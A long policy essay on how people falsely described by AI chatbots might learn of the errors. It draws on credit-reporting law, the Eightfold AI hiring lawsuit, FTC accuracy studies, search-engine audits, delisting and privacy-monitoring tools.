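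Another option is to keep only flagged answers for a short time. Providers already keep flagged conversations longer when they suspect misuse by the user, but no large provider seems to do the same for false statements about other people. At the illustrative error rates used earlier, a checker would flag about 1 output in 1,700, and keeping those for 30 days would expose far fewer readers than keeping everything. But most of the stored answers would be false alarms, and the provider would also need a small random sample of unflagged answers to learn what the checker missed.

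*Watch-lists* would let people ask a provider to look for their names in its answers. A physiotherapist, for example, would register her name and a few details, such as her profession, town and date of birth, and the provider would check new answers against them. This remains a proposal, at least among the large providers.

The extra details would be essential. Suppose 50 people share her name, and readers receive ten answers about each of them. An alert based on the name alone would go off 500 times, and 490 of those answers would be about other people. The provider would also have to verify her identity, because otherwise a violent former partner could register someone's name to find out who was asking about that person. The list would also be sensitive, since people who expect accusations would be especially likely to join it.

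*Encrypted matching* could keep the list secret from the provider. Suppose a professional association holds the list and wants to know whether a name in an AI answer is on it. One well-known method works as follows, with all the arithmetic done modulo a large prime number:

1. The association uses a public formula to turn each name on its list into a number *h*. It raises *h* to a secret power *a* and sends *hᵃ* to the provider.
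2. The provider uses the same formula to turn the name in the answer into a number *k*. It raises *k* to its own secret power *b* and sends *kᵇ* to the association.
3. The association raises this to the power *a* and returns *kᵃᵇ*.
4. The provider raises each *hᵃ* to the power *b*. If any result equals *kᵃᵇ*, the name is on the list.

With suitable numbers, the association cannot work out which name the provider checked, and the provider learns only whether that name matched. Google's Password Checkup uses a related technique to warn people about stolen passwords without revealing the passwords to Google. Encrypted matching is still only an idea for AI answers about people.

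The method would work less well for names than for passwords. A stolen password has to match exactly, but a name can have several spellings. The provider could also work out who was on the list by testing names one by one, so the association would have to limit the number of checks. A match would show only that a name appeared, so someone would still have to read the answer to decide whether it was about the person on the list and accused them falsely.

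### Telling the subject without exposing the reader

Suppose one of these methods works, and the provider knows that it told the landlord a false story about the physiotherapist. It now has to decide whether to tell her. If she applied for only one flat that month, even a notice without names could reveal who had asked. Exposing the landlord may seem a minor harm when she was turned away because of a false accusation, but exposure would be serious for a patient preparing a complaint about her, or for someone who had asked about a violent relative they were hiding from.

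The GDPR does not make clear whether a provider must tell the person. Article 14 normally requires an organisation that obtains someone's data from another source to inform that person within a month. There is an exception where this would take disproportionate effort, which a provider handling billions of messages would probably rely on. The provider may also have no contact details for the physiotherapist, so it would have to collect more information about her to warn her. If it contacted the wrong woman, it would spread the accusation further.

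The provider could better protect readers' privacy by waiting several months and then sending a vaguer notice that combines several incidents and leaves out dates and exact wording. The physiotherapist would still learn that the provider's chatbot had confused her with a convicted fraudster, and she could ask for a correction. But she wouldn't know which landlord or employer had seen the story, so she couldn't ask them to reconsider.

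The provider could also try to reproduce the error in a test and send her the test answer, which would reveal nothing about a real conversation. This would work best for frequent errors. A rare accusation could take more than a thousand attempts to reproduce, and it might depend on details in the landlord's conversation that the provider should not reuse.

It could instead tell the landlord, through a message in his chat saying that an earlier answer might have confused two people with the same name. This would reach the person who can change the decision without revealing his question to anyone. The message would need to arrive quickly to be useful, because after a few days he may have signed a lease with someone else. He would also have to decide whether to tell the physiotherapist, and he may not want to admit why he turned her down.

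If the provider tells neither of them, the landlord's privacy is safe, but he still believes she is a fraudster. He may repeat the story to another landlord, who has no reason to ask the chatbot and will not see any correction it later makes.

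## What credit reports and background checks teach

The landlord who turned down the physiotherapist has her phone number and knows what he read about her and why he rejected her. He could tell her all of this without anyone searching a provider's logs. For decades, US law has required businesses to notify people they reject because of a credit report or a background check.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 responded to an older version of this problem. *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* (Kistler and Bhaumik, 2026), a legal complaint against an AI hiring company, recounts how Senator William Proxmire introduced the bill. He described a company with files on the drinking, marital troubles, affairs and general reputation of 45 million people. Much of the material came from conversations with neighbours. Lenders, insurers and employers could act on such files without the person ever learning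 why. One speaker in the 1970 debate warned of the "possible destruction of his good name without his knowledge". The Senate report on the bill reasoned that a person who doesn't know a report caused their rejection has no chance to "tell his side of the story".

### How the Act gets a report to its subject

The Act regulates *consumer reporting agencies*, companies that regularly assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others for a fee. They include the three nationwide credit bureaus and firms that run background checks. A *consumer report* can cover a person's character, reputation or way of life as well as their debts, if someone uses or expects to use it to decide whether that person qualifies for credit, insurance or a job, or for another purpose listed in the Act. A false story about billing fraud would easily fall within those subjects.

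The table lists the Act's main duties in roughly the order they would affect a job applicant. It draws on Kistler and Bhaumik's account of the Act and on FTC testimony published by the Senate Commerce Committee.

| Duty | Who has to act | What the subject learns |
|---|---|---|
| Follow reasonable procedures to make reports as accurate as possible | Agency | Nothing |
| Get the applicant's written permission before obtaining a report | Employer | That a report is coming |
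| Show people their files on request, including the sources | Agency | The contents, if she asks |
| Supply free credit reports | Nationwide credit bureaus | The contents, if she asks |
| Give the applicant a copy before rejecting her because of it | Employer | The contents, without asking |
| Send a notice after a rejection based on a report | Lender, employer or other user | That a report counted against her, and how to get a free copy |
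| Investigate disputed items and correct errors | Agency | The outcome, once she has found the error and complained |

Agencies must also follow strict procedures when they report public records to employers. They may not report most negative information more than seven years old, except for criminal convictions.

The notice after a rejection is called an *adverse action notice*. Unlike the other duties, this notice and the copy of the report that employers must provide beforehand can reach someone who has no reason to suspect a problem. Anyone can request their file, but the physiotherapist would have to think of doing so and pick the right agency out of many.

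These two duties also divide the work of finding errors sensibly between the employer and the applicant. The employer sends the report to the applicant, who can tell whether it is true. This is the step that most often fails with AI answers. The employer doesn't have to suspect an error to do it; he only has to know that he is about to reject someone because of a report. The notice includes the agency's name, so the applicant also knows where to complain.

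A notice triggered by a rejection doesn't reach someone who is never considered for a job, or someone whose neighbour reads an unflattering report. A notice sent after the decision may also help only with the next application, which is presumably why Congress gave job applicants the chance to see the report beforehand.

### When 1,001 people checked their own files

The right to see one's own file doesn't show how many files contain errors, because few people use it and those who do may have a reason to worry. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) completed a study that resembled a large self-audit. It recruited 1,001 people whose demographics and credit scores matched those of the general public. With help from a study associate, they reviewed 2,968 credit reports, about three each.

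Participants who found a possible error that could affect their credit standing were encouraged to dispute it through the process in the Act. The FTC sent the reports with possible errors to Fair Isaac, which produces the FICO credit score, for rescoring. After the disputes, it collected new reports and compared them with the old ones. The table combines the FTC's results with the more exact percentages in Cento Law's *Highlights From FTC Recent Study On Credit Report Inaccuracy*. The numbers of people are calculated from the percentages.

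| Result | Share of participants | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Found a possible error that might affect their score | 26% | 260 |
| Had at least one report changed after a dispute | 21% | 210 |
| Saw their credit score change as a result | 13% | 130 |
| Had an error serious enough that they might pay more for loans or insurance | 5% | 50 |
| Had a score change of more than 25 points | About 5% | 50 |
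| Had a score change of more than 100 points | 0.4% | 4 |

The 5% in the fourth row are people who moved into a better risk tier after the errors were removed. The FTC has also described this group as about 20% of those who found errors, which is the same result with a smaller denominator.

Credit bureaus had been under a legal duty of accuracy for about four decades by the time of the study, yet a fifth of the participants had an error corrected. Most of the errors made little difference. About one participant in 250 had an error that moved their score by more than 100 points, so a study of 100 people could easily have found none. In AI answers, too, minor errors such as wrong graduation years will probably outnumber serious ones such as false claims of a criminal conviction.

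These percentages are less certain than the sample size suggests. With 1,001 randomly chosen participants, chance alone would move the 21% figure by only about 2.5 percentage points either way. But only 3.9% of the people invited took part, according to PERC (2017), a research organisation that ran its own study of the subject and reads the results more favourably. If people who already suspected an error were more likely to join, the true rate is lower. Every participant also had a coach, so the study doesn't show how many would have spotted the errors alone.

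Disputes worked fairly well for the people who filed them, four out of five of whom had something changed on a report. The FTC later returned to 121 participants who had at least one dispute in which the bureau had disagreed with them. In 2015 it reported that 37 now accepted the disputed information as correct, while the other 84, almost 70%, still believed it was wrong, according to CBS News' *Some credit report errors never get fixed*. The FTC was careful not to count these as proven errors, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC continues to press concerns about credit report accuracy in follow-up report* (2015). No independent record could settle whether the consumer or the bureau was right. If that happens with debts, which leave statements and payment records, it will happen more often with a claim that a physiotherapist is rough with her patients.

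The follow-up also checked how often negative items came back after a bureau had removed them. The same measure makes sense for AI systems, since James Keene alleges that Google's false summaries about him returned for more than a year.

The FTC's method is harder to copy for chatbots. Each participant read the same kind of report, built from the same file, that a lender would receive. A coach who helped the physiotherapist question a chatbot would see new answers rather than the ones the landlord saw.

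### Other people's crimes

Credit reports mostly concern debts. Background checks deal in accusations, and their typical error is closer to the one in the physiotherapist's case.

*The Problem with Criminal Records* (Lageson and Stewart, 2024, in *Criminology*) compared official state records for 101 people from New Jersey with records from two private sources, and also drew on interviews with the participants. One source was a background-check company that the Act regulates, of the type an employer or landlord might use. The other was an unregulated provider, such as a "people search" website. At least one false positive, meaning a charge that was not in the official records, appeared for 60% of participants on the regulated checks and 50% on the unregulated ones. About 90% had at least one false negative, a real charge that the check left out, according to the University of Maryland's *Study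 Shows Background Checks Don't Always Check Out*.

Because so many participants had real charges that a report could omit, they don't represent the general public. Someone with a record gives an agency more chances to make mistakes, by listing a charge wrongly or adding someone else's. The physiotherapist, who has no record, probably faces a risk much lower than 60%. The sample is also too small to support firm conclusions about the ten-point gap between the two sources.

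Still, the regulated checks were not clearly better. Both kinds of company face the same technical problem. In a statement that HR Dive quoted, Stewart attributed the errors partly to matching records on names and dates of birth instead of unique identifiers such as fingerprints. The industry conflates people in this way despite having decades of practice and usually a date of birth, and a chatbot that receives only a name has less information to tell people apart.

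The Act may therefore change what happens after an error more than it changes the number of errors. An employer who rejects an applicant because of a regulated check has to give her a copy, and she can dispute the charge it reports. If the employer instead looks her up on a people-search site without telling her, she doesn't know there is anything to dispute, like the physiotherapist in the landlord example. Chatbots currently resemble people-search sites in this respect.

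Even a regulated report can harm people before they can respond. Romero (2026), in *Class action accuses HR-Revolution of inaccurate employee background reporting*, describes a worker who alleges that a report listed the same charges twice and that she was told to leave the same day. The case is unproven, but it illustrates an unusual kind of error. If the charges were real, software that checked each entry separately would find them all true and miss that the report made it look as if there were twice as many.

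Errors in credit scores can be harder for consumers to detect than errors in credit reports. Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit* reports that Equifax, one of the three nationwide bureaus, agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action over a coding error from spring 2022. The plaintiffs alleged that the bureau sent some incorrect credit scores to third parties for about three weeks. A federal court in Georgia preliminarily approved the settlement on 17 August 2026, more than four years after the error, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). A consumer refused a loan in those weeks could have requested her file, found every debt correctly listed and concluded that the bank had judged her fairly.

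Access to the file would have helped her only if it had included the score the bank saw and a way to tell what that score should have been. The same applies to a recruiter's rating of two out of five.

People who know about an error can't always get it fixed. In January 2026, a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss a woman's claim against three credit reporting agencies. According to Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026), her card issuer had credited late fees and interest back to her account, but her report still showed a growing balance and a debt written off as a loss. She says the agencies didn't reasonably investigate when she disputed it. The court has not decided whether she is right.

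### Why a chatbot doesn't fit

Credit reporting has three features that make the Act workable. The bureau keeps a file on each person, it knows who is buying a report, and the buyer must have one of a limited number of purposes. The bureau must take reasonable steps to verify the buyer's identity and purpose.

A general chatbot usually has none of these. Its provider keeps no entry on the physiotherapist that she could inspect and correct. The provider may store the landlord's conversation, but the model won't use it to generate its next answer about her. The provider doesn't ask why he wants to know, and he may not say. If he typed only her name, the provider couldn't tell from the conversation whether he was a landlord or a patient looking for her opening hours.

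The legal definition reflects the same difference. A consumer reporting agency has to assemble or evaluate information *for the purpose of* supplying consumer reports. An AI company charges fees, and some of its answers bear on people's character and reputation, but a company that built a chatbot to answer questions about everything can say it had no such purpose. Whether it has duties under defamation or data protection law is a separate matter.

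The purpose can change when someone builds a product on the model. Kistler and Bhaumik cite 2013 guidance in which the FTC applied the Act to mobile apps for background screening, and warned that a company doesn't escape the Act merely by saying it isn't a consumer reporting agency. An app that sells landlords an AI-written report on each applicant would be much closer to a background check than the chatbot it's built on, even if both produced the same sentences about the physiotherapist.

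Some of the Act's duties would be awkward to apply to a chatbot even if the law covered it. "Maximum possible accuracy" is a demanding standard for a system that makes up some of its answers. The Act also requires disputed items to be corrected, but a chatbot may have no stored item to correct.

The adverse action notice transfers much better, because it depends on the reader. The landlord has the text and knows his purpose, and the physiotherapist's contact details are on her application. He doesn't need a stored file as long as he keeps a copy of what he read.

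### The case against Eightfold

AI hiring reports may have all three features that chatbots lack, and a lawsuit now in federal court may decide whether the Act covers these reports. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold in a California state court on 20 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026).

Kistler has about 19 years of experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal, through links containing "eightfold.ai/careers". She got no interview. She says nobody asked for her permission to obtain a report, gave her a copy or told her how to dispute it.

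Her account doesn't identify any false statement about her, since she has never seen what Eightfold produced. A defamation claim would probably fail for that reason, but her claim under the Act rests on the missing permission, notice and copy, so she doesn't need to show an error. The National Law Review points out that treating the scores as consumer reports also means the plaintiffs don't have to prove bias. The web address at least gave her a clue that another company was involved, which an applicant whose CV a recruiter pastes into a chatbot doesn't get.

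Kistler and Bhaumik describe how the score is produced, relying mostly on Eightfold's own publications. A language model first compares the applicant's past jobs and skills with the job description. Other software then calculates features such as how many of the required skills the applicant has, whether her seniority fits, how closely she resembles high-performing employees, and how likely she is to join such a company. The system combines these into a score from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5, using tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes. Recruiters get a ranked list, and the plaintiffs say employers often discard low-ranked applicants before a person has looked at them. If so, no one has a chance to notice that something looks odd.

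The parties disagree most over where the information comes from. The plaintiffs say Eightfold's privacy policy covers professional data from LinkedIn, GitHub and the programming site Stack Overflow, along with inferences about applicants' attitudes and intelligence. They also allege that the company keeps applicants' data and can use it to assess them for other jobs. In its latest brief, Eightfold denies compiling dossiers from third-party sources or selling reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026).

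This matters because of guidance on hiring scores that the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published in 2024. The guidance said that a company could count as assembling or evaluating information under the Act if it drew on sources other than the employer receiving the score, including public data and data from other employers. Under that reading, the Act might cover a tool that added outside profiles but not one that only sorted an employer's own applications. The CFPB withdrew the guidance in 2025 (Rumage, 2026, *These Job Seekers Say AI Unfairly Blocked Them From Work*). The Act did not change, but the plaintiffs lost an official interpretation that favoured them.

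Eightfold's other defence is that it makes software for employers' internal use. This would help it even if some data came from outside. It adds that using AI doesn't turn a software company into a reporting agency. TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) supports this position, arguing that "responsibility follows control, not code" and that legislatures should write new rules instead of having courts stretch old ones. The argument has some merit, since an employer who ranks applications in a spreadsheet doesn't need the spreadsheet company to send out notices. But a spreadsheet adds no information about the applicants, so the comparison only works if Eightfold is right about its sources.

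Eightfold moved the case to federal court in San Francisco in March, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI removes privacy case to federal court* (2026). In April it asked the court to dismiss the case, and it filed its reply brief on 9 July. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, still treated the case as undecided at the start of October.

The Act provides for damages of $100 to $1,000 per violation, plus punitive damages. The California law that the plaintiffs also rely on sets a minimum of $10,000 per person. With thousands of applicants, damages under either law could be large enough to persuade companies to start sending copies.

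A victory would help applicants less than they might hope, however. Someone who received her report could correct a wrong employer or a conviction that wasn't hers. But Eightfold also labels applicants with terms such as "team player" and "introvert", according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), and she would find it hard to dispute those labels or a score of 2.5. If the false fraud story had lowered the physiotherapist's score, she would need to see the story as well as the score.

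### Should readers have to tell the subject?

Lawmakers could leave the definition of a reporting agency unchanged and put a duty on those who read AI answers. A landlord, employer, lender or insurer who turned someone down partly because of an AI answer about them would have to send that person the text of the answer.

The main advantage of such a duty is that it would find errors about individuals, which random sampling hardly ever does. Suppose three landlords reject the physiotherapist after receiving the false fraud story, and only 30% of landlords comply with the duty. The chance that at least one of them tells her is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If the provider samples 1 in 100,000 answers, the chance that it samples any of those three is about 0.003%.

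It would also need no new surveillance, because the provider wouldn't have to keep or read anyone's conversations and the physiotherapist would see only an answer about herself. She would get the exact words, which she could send to the provider as evidence. False alarms would waste little time, because she could dismiss a true statement in seconds, whereas a reviewer at the provider might spend an hour on it without reaching a conclusion.

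The duty might help even before anyone sends a notice, because a landlord who knows he has to show an applicant the accusation has a reason to check it first or ask her about it.

A landlord who consults a chatbot could ignore the notice rule without anyone knowing. He can say that another applicant was a better fit, which may be partly true. Credit bureaus keep records of who bought a report, so an investigator can find the buyers and ask whether they sent notices. There is no comparable list of landlords who consulted a chatbot, unless the provider searches its logs for them.

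Since July 2023, New York City employers have had to give candidates ten business days' notice before using an AI tool in hiring or promotion, and publish an annual bias audit. In December 2025, the state comptroller found the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing complaints sent to the wrong place and superficial reviews, according to Mills. The city began investigating on its own initiative in January 2026 and issued its first real fines. A rule that relies on complaints from people who don't know it was broken will probably need inspections like these, which are far easier to do with large employers than with individual landlords.

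The New York notice also gives the candidate too little information. She learns that software will assess her, but she doesn't see its output. Someone who receives these notices with every application will soon stop reading them. Newer legislation varies in what people must be told. A California bill on firing and discipline, which the legislature passed in August 2026, would require employers to tell workers what data an automated system used and how to reach a human reviewer. Mills reported that the bill was awaiting the governor's signature. Colorado has replaced its earlier AI law with one that centres on notice and disclosure and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*. For false statements about people, the useful part of any such law is a requirement to give them the text itself.

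Some readers should not have to disclose anything, such as a woman who asks a chatbot whether a new partner has been violent. A patient choosing a physiotherapist makes a decision that costs someone money, but nobody would expect him to write to each one he rejects. The Act already draws a workable line by covering decisions about credit, insurance, jobs and similar matters, but not private curiosity. A disclosure duty with the same limits would not apply to the woman or the patient.

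It can also be hard to tell whether an AI answer influenced a decision. A recruiter may read an AI summary above his search results, forget it, and feel vaguely doubtful about the applicant a week later, honestly believing that the summary played no part. If a duty applied only when the AI answer caused the rejection, he could conclude that it didn't apply to him. A rule would be easier to apply if it covered any allegation of wrongdoing that the reader looked at before rejecting the person, whatever weight he says he gave it.

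Readers might also fear that a notice would be used as evidence against them. A reader who sends the physiotherapist the false accusation is in effect admitting that he believed it. Lawmakers could protect readers who disclose promptly and reconsider in good faith, so that staying silent is riskier than disclosing.

On balance, a duty seems justified for businesses that make many such decisions. They can write the step into their procedures, regulators can inspect them, and US employers already do nearly the same thing with background checks. The case is weaker for a landlord with one flat, who may never hear of the rule. He would be more likely to comply if the chatbot reminded him when he pasted in a rental application and offered to prepare a copy for the applicant.

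How much this helped would depend on when the landlord sent the physiotherapist the text. If he sends it after signing a lease with someone else, she can warn the provider and prepare for the next landlord. If he has to send it a few days before he decides, as employers do with background checks, she can reply that the convicted woman lives in another city and has a different date of birth, and she might still get the flat.

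## What search engines teach about monitoring a name

If the landlord never sends the physiotherapist a copy of what he read, she can still look herself up. People have long done this with search engines, and it used to work fairly well. She needed nobody's permission to run the search. The results changed slowly, so a page near the top on Monday was usually still there on Friday. She saw much the same results as a landlord who typed the same name. Each result led to a website whose owner she could ask for a correction.

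A newspaper report of a fraud trial under her name would have been hard for her to miss for long, even though search results vary. Search engines adjust them to the searcher's location and history, and Grossman and colleagues found that even the ordinary results of two identical, simultaneous searches differed somewhat. The table shows how much less she can learn about AI answers by searching her own name.

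| | Ordinary search results | AI search summary | Chatbot answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can she see it without the reader's help? | Yes | Only if a summary appears for her too | No, it stays in the reader's account |
| Does it stay the same? | Mostly, from one day to the next | The wording nearly always changes | The model writes a new answer each time |
| Does she see what the reader saw? | Largely, if she types the same name | Less reliably, since small changes in the query matter | Only by luck, since the answer also depends on earlier messages and pasted documents |

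Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* advises users to ask several versions of a question to get the best answers. That is sensible advice for a landlord, but the physiotherapist would have more answers to check.

### An audit of 2,184 names

Someone who searches only her own name can also miss a harm that shows up only across many names. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, found that searching for her own name brought up the advertisement "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sells public records, and it had no arrest record for that name. Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, tested whether such ads appeared more often for names associated with Black people. Her audit had four steps:

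1. She chose 63 first names that American parents give mostly to Black babies or mostly to white babies, nearly all of them from two earlier studies of birth records.
2. She found real people with those first names by searching for each name with a degree such as PhD or MD, and by using PeekYou, a site that compiles people's online profiles. This produced 2,184 full names. Photographs, where she could find them, matched the expected race for 88% of the Black-associated names and 96% of the white-associated ones.
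3. In September and October 2012, she searched for each full name once on google.com and once on reuters.com, a news site that carried ads supplied by Google. She cleared the browser's cookies before each search so that earlier searches would not affect the next.
4. She recorded every ad and compared the wording for the two groups of names.

The table shows how many of Instant Checkmate's ads suggested that the person had an arrest record.

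| Site | Black-associated names | White-associated names |
|---|---|---|
| reuters.com | 291 of 488 ads (60%) | 308 of 638 ads (48%) |
| google.com | 335 of 366 ads (92%) | 53 of 66 ads (80%) |

Chance is unlikely to explain either gap. The Reuters percentages are less certain than they look, because these counts add up to 599 arrest ads, but Sweeney also gives a total of 544 for that site. The Google figures show a gap in the same direction, though.

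A man named Darnell could have found the ad about himself by searching for his own name, but that search would not have shown him that 84% of the Instant Checkmate ads for Darnells on Reuters mentioned an arrest, compared with 23% of those for Jills. If he was competing with a Jill for a job, he had no reason to suspect that an employer who looked them both up would see an arrest mentioned only beside his name.

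Sweeney did not need to know which of the 2,184 people had been arrested, which is a great advantage when auditing private people, whose records are often hard to find. In the examples she checked, the ads' wording did not match the arrest records. Three women named Jill had arrest records in the company's database, but their ads did not mention arrest. But comparing groups can reveal unequal treatment without showing which ads were misleading.

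The audit also could not establish the cause without internal data from the companies. Instant Checkmate said it had given Google the same ad text for groups of surnames, not first names, so the difference might have arisen in Google's system for choosing ads.

The same design could work for chatbots. An auditor could ask the same neutral question about each of thousands of names in matched groups and count how often the answers allege misconduct. One answer per name would be enough to compare the groups, but far too little to assure any one person that the chatbot doesn't make such allegations about her.

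### How researchers audit search results

Clearing cookies removes one influence on search results. Other audits vary such influences deliberately or collect the pages that real users see.

With *scripted accounts*, software creates user profiles that differ in one respect, such as age or past searches, and runs the same query from each. Any consistent difference in the results must come from that one difference in the profiles. This could show, for example, whether a profile that often searches for rental properties gets more warnings about a tenant's past. But the profiles are artificial, and the auditor still chooses the queries.

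*Repeated queries by place* are the same search run from many locations, often at regular intervals. They show local differences and when an error appears, disappears or returns. Location could matter a lot to someone with a namesake. A search from the physiotherapist's town might bring up her practice, while a search from the city where the other woman stood trial might bring up the fraud case. If she searches only from home, she may never see the results a landlord elsewhere sees.

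In *data donation*, volunteers install a browser extension that copies their search results to researchers. Before Germany's 2017 election, AlgorithmWatch recruited more than 4,000 people whose browsers regularly searched Google for the names of parties and leading politicians. The results for politicians differed little between volunteers, which supports the idea that a person could once learn roughly what others saw by searching for her own name. The project used fixed queries, but an extension would have to copy whatever its users typed to capture the landlord's question.

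Unlike scripted accounts or repeated queries, donated chats could give outside researchers the exact words that readers received. But the physiotherapist would have no say in whether the landlord donated a chat containing her rental application, and a landlord who has just rejected someone over an accusation may be especially unwilling to donate.

### Autocomplete and the Wulff dispute

Search engines can damage a person's reputation through autocomplete, which suggests ways to complete a query based largely on what other people have searched for. In 2012 Bettina Wulff, whose husband Christian had resigned as Germany's president earlier that year, sued Google because it suggested words such as "escort" and "prostitute" after her name. Google argued that its software generated the suggestions automatically from other users' searches.

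Binns and Edwards write that a court found Google liable for infringing Wulff's right of personality, but the 2013 judgment they cite came from a different case. A company and its founder had complained that Google's suggestions linked the founder's name with Scientology and fraud. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that such suggestions could violate personality rights because a user might think the connection was real. But Google did not have to check suggestions in advance and became responsible only once it knew of a violation. Wulff and Google settled her case in 2015.

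Waiting for a complaint was workable because people could find the autocomplete suggestions about themselves by typing their own names. The suggestions also gave them some idea of what other people were searching for. Wulff, for example, could see that enough users were searching for the rumour to make it a suggestion.

Chatbots leave no such public trace of their users' questions. Google may suggest nothing about the physiotherapist because too few people search for her, but her namesake's trial could lead it to suggest "fraud" after their shared name. That would at least warn her that an AI system might confuse the two of them.

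### Delisting starts with a search

Since 2014, Europeans have been able to ask search engines to remove some results about themselves, which is called *delisting*. In a case involving Google Spain, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Google must, on request, remove links to information about a person that is "inaccurate, inadequate, irrelevant or excessive", as Fortune (2018) summarises it. The page itself stays online, and Google can refuse if the public interest in the information is strong enough.

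By early 2018, Google had received 655,000 requests to remove almost 2.5 million links, and had removed 43.4% of those links. Zee Business' *FB, X & YouTube pages most delisted from Google Search* reports a later count by the security company Surfshark, which found requests covering more than 5.6 million pages over eight years, about half of them successful. Polskie Radio's *Surge in Polish requests to remove search results* (2026) reports that Google received nearly 24,200 requests from Poland in 2025, up from about 13,800 the year before, and approves about half. More than 90% of the requests came from private individuals.

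These figures show how often Google grants requests, but they don't measure how many people have grounds to make one. Poland has about 37 million people, so at most one in roughly 1,500 made a request in 2025. The others may have had nothing to remove, or may never have looked. To make a request, a person has to find the link, know that the right exists and fill in the form. Persistent or professional complainants can also account for a large share of requests. In the first five years, about 1,000 requesters made 16% of them.

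Even people who get that far may receive a poor response. Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process* reports that the court found Google relied too heavily on standardised, automated replies. Members of a digital rights association brought the case together. A group case helps people who cannot afford to sue alone, but it still depends on somebody noticing the problem.

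Delisting also requires a link. If an AI summary invents a suspension, there may be no page for the physiotherapist to ask Google to remove. If it attributes her namesake's conviction to her, the newspaper reports behind it are accurate and concern someone else. An English judge noted a similar difficulty in a 2009 case about search excerpts that associated a company's trading names with words like "scam". According to Binns and Edwards, he said that Google could block a known web address but could not "merely press a button" to stop the words from ever reappearing.

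The closest equivalent for a chatbot is OpenAI's form for removing personal data from ChatGPT's responses. Its grounds for removal closely resemble those in the 2014 ruling. The physiotherapist would have to send proof of identity, such as a government ID, along with the chat links, which she could supply only if she reproduced the error. OpenAI also considers whether the information helps users assess someone's professional services, which could count against her if she couldn't prove that the billing fraud story was false. A successful request would not affect search engines or other companies' chatbots.

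It is unclear how many people have used this route. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 76,626 correction requests worldwide for 2024. OpenAI fulfilled 98.6% of them at least in part and took less than 72 hours on average. That rate is much higher than the roughly half for delisting, which suggests that most were routine corrections to users' own account details. The totals do not separate such corrections from complaints by people described in someone else's chat.

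### Alerts about your own name

Alert tools save people from searching repeatedly. Google Alerts, the simplest, sends an email when Google finds new web pages that match a chosen phrase. Most of the physiotherapist's alerts might be about her namesake's trial. She would learn from them that the two women could be confused, but not whether an AI system had confused them.

Google launched a more targeted tool, "Results about you", in 2022. It initially made it easier for people to request the removal of results containing their phone number, home address or email address, according to Romain (2023) in *New privacy tools to help you stay safe and in control online*. Google's *Protect your personal information and easily take action on outdated content* (2025) announced a redesigned version that scans for these details and alerts the user to new results. In February 2026 Google extended the tool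 to passport, driver's licence and Social Security numbers, starting in the US. The tool has more than 10 million users, according to Wong (2026) in *Stay in control of your personal information online*.

To use it, people enter their name and the details they want Google to look for, and can add nicknames, a maiden name and several addresses. Google regularly checks its search results and notifies them if it finds a match. Ellis (2026), in *I ignored this Google privacy feature for 4 years*, set it up in about five minutes with her home address, phone number and three email addresses. Google completes the first scan within six hours, and hers found nothing.

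This would not help the physiotherapist find the fraud story. The tool looks for contact details and identity numbers, which a false accusation need not contain. Google's help page describes only search results that lead to web pages and does not mention AI Overviews or AI Mode, its conversational search. The tool also has no removal button for results from newspapers, government bodies and educational institutions, which Google considers valuable to the public.

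The tool shows that millions of people will give a company sensitive information in return for monitoring. Google says it encrypts the details and uses them only to run and improve the service, not to personalise its other products. A watch-list for AI answers would require similar trust but would be much harder to run, because software can match a phone number far more reliably than it can tell apart two people with the same name.

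Google has also begun offering AI Mode's information monitoring to all users worldwide, after first limiting it to paying subscribers (Southern, 2026, *Google Rolls Out AI Mode Info Monitoring To All Users Globally*). A person could presumably ask it to look for new information about herself, but she would get another AI answer of her own and would not see the answers other people receive.

Website owners can get more information. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* describes reports on which of a site's pages appear in AI responses, how often and in which countries. The physiotherapist has a web page with her opening hours, so she might learn that AI answers were displaying it, but not what those answers said about her. The report would probably also miss an answer based only on articles about her namesake.

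No major chatbot provider appears to offer alerts to the people its answers describe. Marketing companies sell services that ask several chatbots the same questions each day and track how they describe a brand. An individual could use something similar for her own name, but it would be an automated self-audit and would miss the same kinds of statements as a manual one.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

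A regulator can require a company to look for problems that nobody has reported. The EU's Digital Services Act does this for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which, according to Euronext, include the spread of illegal content and risks to fundamental rights, elections and public security. Google Search and Microsoft's Bing have had these duties since 2023.

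The companies must also pay an independent auditor to check at least once a year whether they have complied with the Act, and must then publish the auditor's report. Approved researchers can apply through a national regulator for the internal data they need to study systemic risks. That access could have helped Sweeney, who could see which ads Google displayed but not how its system had chosen them.

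A false accusation against a private person could be both illegal content and a violation of her fundamental rights. But the Act does not specifically require tests for such statements, so an auditor can examine how a company assesses its risks without searching for a named person. No audit published so far appears to have measured how often a search engine makes false statements about private individuals. Companies may regard such statements as separate disputes rather than a systemic risk, especially if few of those affected complain.

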